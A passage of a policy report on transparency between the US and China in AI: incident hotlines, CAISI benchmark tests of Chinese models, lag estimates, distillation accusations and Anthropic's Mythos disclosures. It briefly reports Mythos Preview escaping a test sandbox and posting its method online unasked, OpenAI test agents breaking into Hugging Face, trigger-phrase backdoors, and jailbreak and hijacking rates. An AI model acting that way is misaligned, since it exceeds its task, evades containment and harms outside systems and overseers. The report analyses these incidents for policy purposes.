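Some invented figures show how much a notice could calm Beijing. Say that after tracing the connection, Chinese officials think an accident and a deliberate operation equally likely. They believe that Washington would report 90% of accidents and would send a false notice to cover 10% of its operations. Once a notice arrives, the chance that the intrusion was deliberate falls from 50% to

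0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 10%.

If they believed that Washington sent false notices with 60% of its operations, the chance would fall only to 40%.

A trusted channel also makes silence more alarming. With the first set of figures, the chance of a deliberate operation rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90% if no notice comes. But Washington can report only the accidents it knows about. If American companies told it about only half of their accidents in time, it would report 45% of them, and silence should raise the chance only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.55), or 62%. Chinese officials who overestimated how much Washington knows would still put the chance at 90%, and might retaliate for an accident that no American official had heard of.

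### What earlier crisis lines achieved

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their leaders' messages travelled. It was a teleprinter line, and each side wrote in its own language. Its first serious use came during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were going only to investigate. An AI notice would likewise explain something alarming that the other side may already be able to see.

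The United States and the Soviet Union had a hotline for years before they agreed, in 1971, to notify each other at once of accidents that might set off a nuclear weapon. A hotline can therefore be useful before countries agree on what they must report over it. This precedent fits AI less well, because officials could recognise a possible nuclear explosion without a shared definition. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche cites the Cold War contacts as a precedent but warns that Washington and Beijing lack shared criteria for when to notify each other and a shared understanding of how to respond. One side could then mistake a technical failure for an attack.

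Direct lines between Washington and Beijing have a worse record. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, killing three people. Lim and Kok write that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, although the two presidents had had a hotline since 1998. President Bill Clinton did not speak to Jiang Zemin until a week after the bombing. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the Pentagon.

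The equipment was not the problem in either case. A leader who takes such a call has to respond before the government has settled its position, and refusing the call is a way to show anger. A written notice about an AI incident would partly avoid this problem because it can be useful even if the receiver only reads it. But the receiver may not believe the explanation. After the Belgrade bombing, the US government blamed a targeting error, and many people in China never believed it.

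### Whether either government would use the channel

In Lim and Kok's report, Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, is optimistic about the channel. He says it does not require the two countries to trust each other first, only to recognise that both are vulnerable. He expects named contacts, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures to help them clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, also considered the New York meeting a success, but he thought substantive progress would come only after the two sides had built trust.

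Sun is right about the sender, because a government whose company has just broken into a Chinese port wants to prevent retaliation whether or not it trusts Beijing. But the receiver has to decide whether to believe the notice, which requires either trust or details it can check. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, which seems a sensible way to practise. The two sides could, for instance, send each other notices about invented incidents and see whether the forms make sense in both languages.

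Manoj Harjani, of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, agrees that the channel would be easy to set up but doubts that the two governments will use it well. A government is most tempted to stay silent when the victim has noticed nothing, because a notice would then create the dispute it was meant to prevent. The governments are therefore likely to report incidents that the other side has already detected or soon will. Those reports would still be valuable, since such incidents are the most likely to provoke retaliation, but each country would remain unaware of intrusions that its own defenders had missed.

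Harjani also points out that the plan has no role for companies. Companies run the tests, so they usually learn of an escape before any official does, and they account for most of the American delay in the example above. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could try out cooperation before the federal government was ready. California can regulate the several leading American developers based there, but it cannot assure Beijing that an American intelligence agency was not behind an intrusion.

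The channel also would not slow the race between the two countries, as Harjani observes. It could still serve its purpose, as the Moscow link did while both sides went on building missiles.

### Talks as a way to gather intelligence

Some Americans defend the dialogue on different grounds. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports a discussion in July at which former officials argued that talks would be worth holding even for their own sake. Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going". Without it, she argued, Washington would no longer be able to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone how to exploit them.

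The first half of Chu's argument is close to Keohane's case for regular contact, but the second half describes the danger that makes states refuse openness in Coe and Vaynman's theory. She was speaking to an American audience, and appealing to self-interest is probably the best way to win over people who see any meeting with Chinese officials as a concession. But Chinese officials can also read her argument in the *South China Morning Post*.

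Beijing already had grounds for suspicion. In July, Chinese state media and commentators were saying that Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand in AI, according to Asia Times (2026). If Beijing expects the Americans to search every answer for weaknesses, it will send diplomats with prepared statements instead of engineers. The Americans would then learn less about Chinese AI, and the dialogue would lose the people best able to compare testing methods or define an incident.

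The incident channel can carry less risk of accidental disclosure than the dialogue if the two governments keep them separate. A duty officer filling in a short, fixed form has little chance to reveal more than intended, and each government can decide in advance what the form will reveal. But a short form may leave out the details that would make a notice believable.

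## American government tests of Chinese models

Chinese developers publish the parameters of many of their strongest AI models. CAISI downloads and tests them, so American officials can learn what the models can do without waiting for an incident notice. This requires neither a treaty nor trust in Beijing, and the results are hard to dismiss as bluff. If rivals publish their best models, arguably nobody needs an institution to make their capabilities visible.

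### Five rounds of tests

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more of the programming and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were about 12 times as likely to obey an attacker's instructions as agents built on the American models. With a common jailbreak, that DeepSeek model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. The announcement did not include an estimate of how many months DeepSeek lagged behind.

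Two months later CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The model scored 40% on the hacking benchmark Cybench, the same as DeepSeek's V3.1, while GPT-5 scored 73.5%. Kimi slightly beat GPT-5 on one set of maths problems. CAISI also measured political bias in four languages. The model agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese but only 7% when asked in English, so a tester who used only English would have missed most of the bias. CAISI again did not estimate a lag.

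CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. In DeepSeek's own results, the model was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's tests it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek had chosen which benchmarks to report, whereas CAISI fixed its list in advance and included tests whose questions were not public. In three maths contests V4 scored 96 or 97%, within three points of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a set of hard hacking puzzles, CAISI estimated V4's score at 32% from a sample of the puzzles, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5.

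In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's overall ability close to that of GPT-5.2, released six months before it, and its hacking ability close to that of Opus 4.6, released four months before it. CAISI tested both hacking and safeguards, and Z.ai had published no results on either. In ten trials, GLM-5.2 never refused to help build an exploit (code that attacks a known flaw).

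Moonshot launched Kimi K3 online on 16 July and promised to release the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published their test results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the leading American models averaged 76%. The most serious result was running code of the model's choice on the target, which the American models achieved for 20 of the 41 flaws on average and Kimi K3 for none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, which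 showed that it could break into a small, weakly defended network by itself.

### How far behind was Kimi K3?

Other testers put Kimi K3 much closer to the lead. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) ranked it second on a private test of office work, with 1,543 points to 1,574 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Fable 5 in a web page design test. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, wrote that China had caught up. The headline of Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. The AI commentator thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought the model was at least four months behind and probably six.

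| Model | Estimate by | Ability | Lag behind American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's figures | Overall | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Overall | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Kimi K3 | thezvi | Overall | 4 months or more, probably 6 |
| Kimi K3 | Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce | Overall | A couple of weeks |

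These figures can all be right only if they measure different things, since a model can be weeks behind at office work and many months behind at hacking. American officials who fear cyberattacks should care most about the hacking results.

### Reasons to doubt CAISI, and to believe it

A Chinese official would have good reason to expect slanted results from CAISI. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, presented the 2025 results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates". The plan CAISI works under directs it to look for foreign influence in rivals' models, and its main findings on DeepSeek counted Chinese party narratives but not American ones.

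The later reports are drier, and some of their findings favour Chinese models. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than a comparable American one, but in 2026 it found V4 cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. It also judged GLM-5.2 probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models. An American official who wanted to belittle Chinese AI would have little reason to publish these favourable findings, so they make the unfavourable ones more credible.

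Chinese claims about model capability rest mainly on the developers' own figures. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, while CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test. PortBench is probably the better guide to GLM-5.2's capability, but Z.ai cannot check it.

The comparison also favours the American side in one respect. American companies let CAISI test their models with some safeguards switched off, and CAISI included Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not put on general sale. CAISI has no way to include a Chinese model on restricted release. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%, so the gap is 36 points if Mythos Preview counts and 20 if it does not.

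### Turning a score into months

CAISI borrows its method from school exams. It treats models as students and tasks as questions, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that the chance of success is

1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ))).

It then rescales ability so that each 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time.

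To get a lag, CAISI looks for the date at which American models stood where the Chinese model stands now. The same conversion is simpler on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks. The best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a Chinese model 7 points behind the best American one is

7 / 14 = 0.5 years, or six months, behind.

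The lag in months depends on how fast the leading models improve. If they sped up to 28 points a year, a 7-point gap would equal three months, although the Chinese model would be no closer in ability. thezvi made this point about Kimi K3, writing that the lag was shorter than before but that "the months are denser now".

Sampling error affects the estimate less than the choice of tests does. CAISI gives V4's score a margin of 28 points either way. If 460 points correspond to roughly eight months of American progress, that margin equals about two weeks. Choosing DeepSeek's tests over CAISI's moved the estimate by six months.

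A single lag figure also doesn't show how dangerous the models have become. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the best closed models. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, said that Chinese models could no longer be assumed to be "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. Its evidence was an American developer's finding in September that Z.ai's newest open model built exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months before. Five months is hardly different from six, but a model six months behind can now do things that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release in April.

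### What a download leaves out

CAISI has better access to a released model than most inspectors could hope for. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so Z.ai never saw the questions. It can also study a model's safeguards. However, it left GLM-5.2's built-in refusals in place, so its results show only the minimum that a criminal could extract. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, removing the refusals costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

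The parameters provide much less information about how the model was made. They show its size, which developers usually announce anyway. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* gives 2.8 trillion parameters and names the main features of the design. But the computing power used in training also depends on how much data the developer ran through the model, and the total for the project depends on how many earlier attempts failed. A downloaded file doesn't record either figure. It also doesn't list the training data, so CAISI cannot determine just by reading the file whether the developer copied an American model.

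Model tests reveal even less about military use. The committee's report has an annex on Z.ai and the Chinese military's cyber force, but no test of GLM-5.2 could have produced evidence on that subject. Intentions also leave no trace in a model's parameters, except possibly when a developer has trained the model to write flawed code whenever a certain phrase appears. Testers would probably miss this unless they happened to try the phrase. The committee warns that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect.

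The redundancy argument therefore holds only for information about capabilities, one of the three kinds, and only for models that a developer chooses to release. It has almost no bearing on conduct, which an incident notice or an inspection would cover.

### The model that nobody has released

Suppose that the best public American model scores 170 on the Epoch index and the best public Chinese model scores 163, for an estimated lag of six months. If a Chinese company has an unreleased model that scores 168, the true gap is 2 points, or about seven weeks, even though every published score is correct. If an American company also has an unreleased model, at 177, the gap is 9 points, or nearly eight months. Neither government can tell which case it is in by testing public models more carefully.

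Comparing release dates causes a similar error. An American company might finish a model four months before launching it, while a Chinese company finishes its equivalent only one month before launch. If the Chinese model launched eight months after the American one, it was finished eleven months after.

Moonshot provided a real example in October 2026. It removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an upgraded K3, and China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company had deliberately limited the model's attacking ability. According to The Next Web, this cut the score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, while the original K3 had scored 33%. A foreign tester who downloads the model will measure something close to 81%. The 90.5% score is the better guide to what Moonshot can build, but it is known only because the company disclosed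 it. A company that wanted to hide its capabilities could remove the same material without disclosing the change.

### Is the window closing?

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November without releasing the weights, and said the model rivalled those of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 went first to trusted partners. The House Homeland Security Committee cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

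The joint test of Kimi K3 took place before the weights came out, so it gives some idea of what CAISI would lose without them. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited the institutes to a few hacking tests. They had to estimate its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, with a wider margin of error than for other models. Testing through a Chinese company's service also means sending the test questions to that company, which makes it risky to use secret questions.

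However, Moonshot kept its promise, reported by Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, to release the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November. China's State Council also wants an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", which closed models would do little to build. Chinese companies will therefore probably keep releasing strong models, but their best public models will probably become a poorer guide to their best internal ones. Leading American laboratories already have stronger models than the ones they sell, and Chinese laboratories have the same reasons to hold models back.

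Public access to CAISI's findings also depends on decisions in Washington. In June 2026, unnamed sources told the *Wall Street Journal* that the Trump administration had ordered CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter that asked the White House about the reported pause and praised CAISI for publicly comparing Chinese and American models. CAISI published reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, so any pause did not end its reporting on Chinese models. But no agreement requires CAISI to publish, and an official can order it to stop.

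### What Beijing can learn in return

China cannot download and test American frontier models in the same way, because their developers do not release the weights. Chinese laboratories can download weaker American models such as gpt-oss, but for the strongest ones they rely on paid access and on what Americans publish.

Paid access to American models is a poor substitute. American companies restrict it by region, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. A Chinese tester who does get access can test only the public version, with its safeguards, and will tend to underestimate what the model could do for the US government. American security agencies have also advised companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect copying. A Chinese laboratory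 that runs a large batch of test questions could easily be mistaken for a copier, and would not know whether the answers had been altered.

Published evaluations give China information about American AI. CAISI's reports contain the US government's own scores for American models, including Mythos Preview, measured with some safeguards off. In November Xinhua reported on METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic, which found that the company's models had recently been improving at perhaps twice their earlier pace, mainly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic had volunteered internal data but could refuse requests and cut unpublished material from the report. It cut estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts of future models, which METR's researchers considered most of the evidence that mattered to their conclusions. Chinese readers therefore learned that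 Anthropic was speeding up but very little about how.

### The accusation of copying

American officials have also learned about Chinese conduct without any institution. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes millions of requests since late 2024 to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies say the companies evaded regional limits through resellers known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies also call distillation the core of the companies' strategy and think the Chinese government likely knew about it. Lim and Kok report that China called the accusation "groundless".

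American companies can see the requests that reach their systems, so the claim that large-scale copying took place has a plausible basis. Tying the copying to particular firms is harder when the requests pass through resellers. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025, about seven months before GPT-5. GPT-5 could have helped with later versions of V3, but not with the original R1.

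The claim about Kimi K3 fits better. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5, which came out in June, only weeks before K3. That left time to use the data in refinement, but not in the long first phase of training on general text that comes before it. Thezvi independently judged K3 closer to the frontier in refinement than in the first phase. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain K3's weak hacking scores, which would make sense if American safeguards had blocked the answers Moonshot needed to copy.

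If the accusation is true, it changes what the lag implies about future competition. A Chinese laboratory six months behind through its own research could overtake, while one that depends on copying would fall back if it lost access. CAISI's scores cannot distinguish the two cases, so American officials need information about conduct to interpret the scores. They have that information only as an accusation, which Beijing rejects. The agencies accept that distillation can be an ordinary research technique, but the two governments have not agreed on when it becomes theft, and they have no neutral body to examine the companies' records. George Chen, the consultant who welcomed the New York meeting, thought that later rounds of the US–China dialogue could take up the subject.

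## What the Claude Mythos disclosures told rival states

Beijing cannot download the best American models, but it can read their developers' safety reports, which may reveal progress as the warnings in Ding's model do. Claude Mythos Preview is the best case for finding out how much they reveal. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and declined to make it generally available, largely because it was so good at hacking, but published a report of more than 240 pages on it. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translates a popular Chinese technology account's comment that Anthropic would not let people use its strongest model but was "telling you exactly how strong that model is".

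### What Anthropic and outside testers published

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on all ten attempts at each of the 35 Cybench puzzles that the company ran. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model has to reproduce known flaws in real software, it scored 83%, against 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. The improvement was larger in a test on an old version of the Firefox browser, where Opus 4.6 had turned flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so very reliably, although nearly all its successes used the same two flaws.

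Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had also found thousands of serious flaws unknown to software makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Under this project, Anthropic gave access to organisations that would use the model for defence. The named partners included the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations joined them. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations and reported that over 10,000 serious flaws had been found so far.

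UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gave outsiders a check on these claims. The model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. But the simulated network had no defenders, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-protected one. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial system. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* quotes the institute's finding, about a month later, that a newer version had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

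In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws, and Epoch AI found a real jump in that ability. It was much less sure of a jump in the ability to find flaws. Across 21 large organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but the partners were also searching harder, with up to $100 million in free use of the model. In curl, heavily audited software whose maintainers had already used other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

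### What a rival could use

These publications vary in how much they would help a competing laboratory.

| What a rival could learn | What Anthropic and the testers published | Likely use |
|---|---|---|
| That the ability is possible | A model can find and exploit unknown flaws in major software with little human help | Confirms that the goal is realistic |
| How large it is | Benchmark scores, simulated attacks, comparison with the trend | A target, and a way to measure the distance to it |
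| How Anthropic reached it | Better general coding and reasoning, from research advances that Anthropic does not describe | A broad direction but no method |
| Which safeguards exist | Vetted partners, monitoring for misuse, plans to block some requests in models on general sale | Ideas for its own safeguards |

The scores are the most precise part of the disclosures. A Chinese laboratory can run the public benchmarks on its own models and see how far behind it is. Anthropic continued to help with this through *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), which again addressed how to measure that ability.

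Fearon's reasoning implies that a rival should be wary of a company's praise for its own product, especially when the company plans to sell shares. One Chinese business publication imagined Anthropic collecting "protection money" from firms that wanted to be defended. Yet few Chinese commentators loudly doubted the capability claims, according to ChinaTalk. They had good reasons to believe the claims, because a British government institute had run its own tests and Anthropic had given up general sales of its strongest model.

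Anthropic revealed much less about its methods. It attributed its recent acceleration to specific advances by human researchers, called the details "research-sensitive" and shared more of them only with external reviewers. It did say that staff began using an early version widely on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, which helps a rival estimate how far ahead the company's internal models are of its public ones.

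An accident in late March may have been more useful to competitors than the safety report. Anthropic leaked nearly 2,000 files of source code while releasing an update to Claude Code, its programming tool. The security researcher Aaron Turner thought the leak shortened the time adversaries would need to catch up. A competitor can study working code line by line, whereas the safety report describes training in a few general paragraphs.

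### How China reacted

The clearest official reaction came in September, when Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Chen wrote in the journal of China's internet regulator that such abilities posed serious risks to the country's critical infrastructure. He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

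Chinese officials had reportedly been worried for some time about the hacking abilities of American models. The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported this concern in early August. A Hong Kong report, 信報財經新聞's *AI丨中國憂Mythos等模型或被用作進攻性武器*, relays more detail from Bloomberg's unnamed sources. They said that Chinese officials feared an attack with Mythos and questioned why Anthropic denied China access for ordinary purposes. They also said that Beijing planned no immediate action against American developers but was preparing responses, possibly including sanctions, in case Washington moved against Chinese AI companies.

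Evidence about Chinese companies is thinner. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) describes security firms and leading universities building AI agents and training specialists to counter such attacks. These plans may well predate April.

Analysts at the Chinese offices of IDC, a consulting firm, worried that Chinese companies would stay exposed to software flaws for longer than Glasswing partners. Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies use much of the same open-source software as American ones, they said, but Glasswing partners could find and fix its flaws early, while Chinese companies would have to search by themselves. An anonymous Chinese security researcher, however, thought it made sense to let large companies prepare their defences first.

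Other Chinese reactions concern Anthropic's politics more than its safety reports. *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) covers the foreign ministry's reply after Dario Amodei urged Washington to curb Chinese AI. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who felt he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". Liu distrusted Anthropic, but he blamed the race on competition among laboratories in general and did not mention the Mythos reports as a cause.

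Chinese officials were therefore alarmed, and at least one said so publicly. No Chinese developer has publicly said that it changed its plans because of the disclosures, so the claim that they made one work faster is an inference.

### Did the disclosures speed up Chinese AI?

Proof that something is possible can make it worth attempting. Suppose a laboratory could spend $100 million training a model to build exploits, and success would be worth $300 million. If it estimates a 20% chance of success, the expected return is $60 million, less than the cost, so it doesn't invest. If a competitor's success raises that estimate to 60%, the expected return is $180 million and it goes ahead.

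This argument is weaker for Mythos Preview than for a technology that needs its own research programme. Anthropic traced the model's hacking skill to its general ability to code and reason. Chinese laboratories were already working hard to improve their models' coding, because customers pay for it, so those models were likely to get better at hacking whether or not the laboratories were aiming for that.

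The timing gives some support to those who suspect acceleration. Epoch AI estimates that, on the old trend, leading models would have reached Mythos Preview's level about seven months after April 2026. A Chinese developer six months behind that trend would have needed about 13 months, until May 2027, or nine months at the low end of Epoch AI's range. But according to the finding that the House Homeland Security Committee cited, Z.ai's newest model built exploits about as well as Mythos Preview only five months after April.

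That is one comparison, by an American developer, and there are other explanations for the speed. AI progress as a whole may have accelerated. Z.ai may also have distilled American models, as American agencies allege, and a large number of answers from a strong model would help a competitor far more than the model's benchmark scores. The Chinese business publication that wrote of protection money similarly warned that once the best models were no longer on public sale, trailing laboratories would be unable to distill them and would struggle even to find out how they worked.

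### What caused the alarm

The alarm is much better documented than any acceleration, and the scores were only part of its cause. On the page that introduced Project Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology" and disclosed that it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials. For a Chinese reader, a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system is less frightening than learning that an American company had built a powerful hacking tool, that Washington knew about it, and that American firms would have the first chance to repair their systems.

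The American government was willing to disrupt a leading American company's business to keep Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from foreigners, and Beijing could also infer from this how much Washington valued the models. When the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to them on 12 June, Anthropic cut off every customer, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026) reports that the government let some of those customers have Mythos 5 two weeks later.

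### Why publish at all?

Rivals would probably have learned of Mythos Preview's abilities within months even without the reports. About 50 organisations had access from the start, and nobody could have hidden the surge in repairs to widely used software. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as an early version of Mythos Preview. The reports gave Chinese analysts a specific score, 73%, when they would otherwise have had only a rough idea of the model's strength.

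Defenders also needed the details that help a rival measure how far behind it is, because those details made the warning believable. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* urged governments to treat the model as an urgent national security risk. Anthropic could have quietly told software makers about individual flaws, but this would not have persuaded hospitals or banks to install updates faster. A warning without figures would have been easy to dismiss as marketing, as some people did even with the figures.

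Other countries also get some of the benefit. When open-source developers publish a fix, a Chinese hospital can install it too. The IDC analysts were right that Glasswing partners get a head start, but Chinese users are still better off than if nobody had found the flaw.

Silence could have alarmed Beijing more than the reports did. If Chinese intelligence had noticed American companies repairing thousands of flaws at once without explanation, it might have concluded that Washington had a secret hacking system and was closing its own gaps before using it. The published results gave Beijing a less dramatic explanation and evidence of the model's limits. Chen still named the model as a threat, so openness did not remove the suspicion, but it gave him a specific model to discuss and test results that his own specialists could examine.

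The publications probably did little to speed up Chinese AI, because they showed China a good deal about how far Anthropic had got but very little about how to match its progress.

### Subjects that are safer to share

Some safety information is more revealing than the rest. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, judged research areas by whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. They concluded that two areas may be suitable for cooperation, the development of verification mechanisms (ways to check claims about AI systems) and shared protocols (common procedures for handling AI safely).

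The Mythos report contains material of the second sort. Anthropic held a 24-hour review before it allowed wide internal use of an early version, and the model passed. Staff then saw a few dozen significant incidents. In one test, the model was told to break out of a closed computer and report back. It did so, then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic admitted that it had not known how risky the early versions were, partly because its automated tests did not resemble long sessions on networked computers.

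A Chinese laboratory could use this lesson to design a better review while learning almost nothing about how to build a stronger model. Hacking tests are much riskier to share, because a laboratory that received the tasks and records of successful attempts could use them to train its own model to hack.

### Ways to reveal less

Testers could publish results for groups of models. UK AISI already reports trends of this kind. In February 2026 it estimated internally that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, which was faster than its estimate of eight months the previous November. Defenders can plan around such a figure without knowing any company's score. But only a few companies build frontier models, so an average hides little. If three models average 60% on a test, and a rival can measure two of them at 50% and 55%, the third must have scored

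3 × 60 − 50 − 55 = 75%.

In practice the institute also named Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as the models that had beaten the trend.

A developer can also delay disclosure. For many software flaws that had not yet been fixed, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the full description of the flaw. Nobody can work out the description from the code, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the text has not changed. A developer could do the same with its test results. It would have to add random text to them first, because otherwise a rival could calculate the code for every score from 0 to 100% and look for a match.

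Results sealed in this way would give a rival no immediate help, but the rival could later use them to check whether the developer had been honest. Over several years, that could build the kind of reputation Keohane thought institutions depend on. However, defenders would get no warning from the results while they were sealed. If task lengths double every 4.7 months, they grow about 2.4-fold during a six-month delay, so defenders would learn of each advance when the next was well under way.

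The remaining option is to tell a trusted intermediary. Anthropic let METR, Epoch AI and government organisations test Mythos Preview before its release, and suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually take over work like Glasswing's. These arrangements can reassure Americans and their allies, but a Chinese official has little reason to accept the word of an American or British reviewer. *Brokerage in the Black Box* proposes using testers from a country that both sides trust, which might work better. These testers could confirm the scores and the list of incidents without learning how Anthropic had built the model or seeing the unpublished research it would be reluctant to share.

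## What governments know about their own AI developers

A trusted tester can confirm only the incidents that a developer knows about. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, and OpenAI took more than a week to realise that the agents were its own. Until then, the US government could not have explained the attack to anyone, whatever channels it had for doing so.

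### Two break-ins

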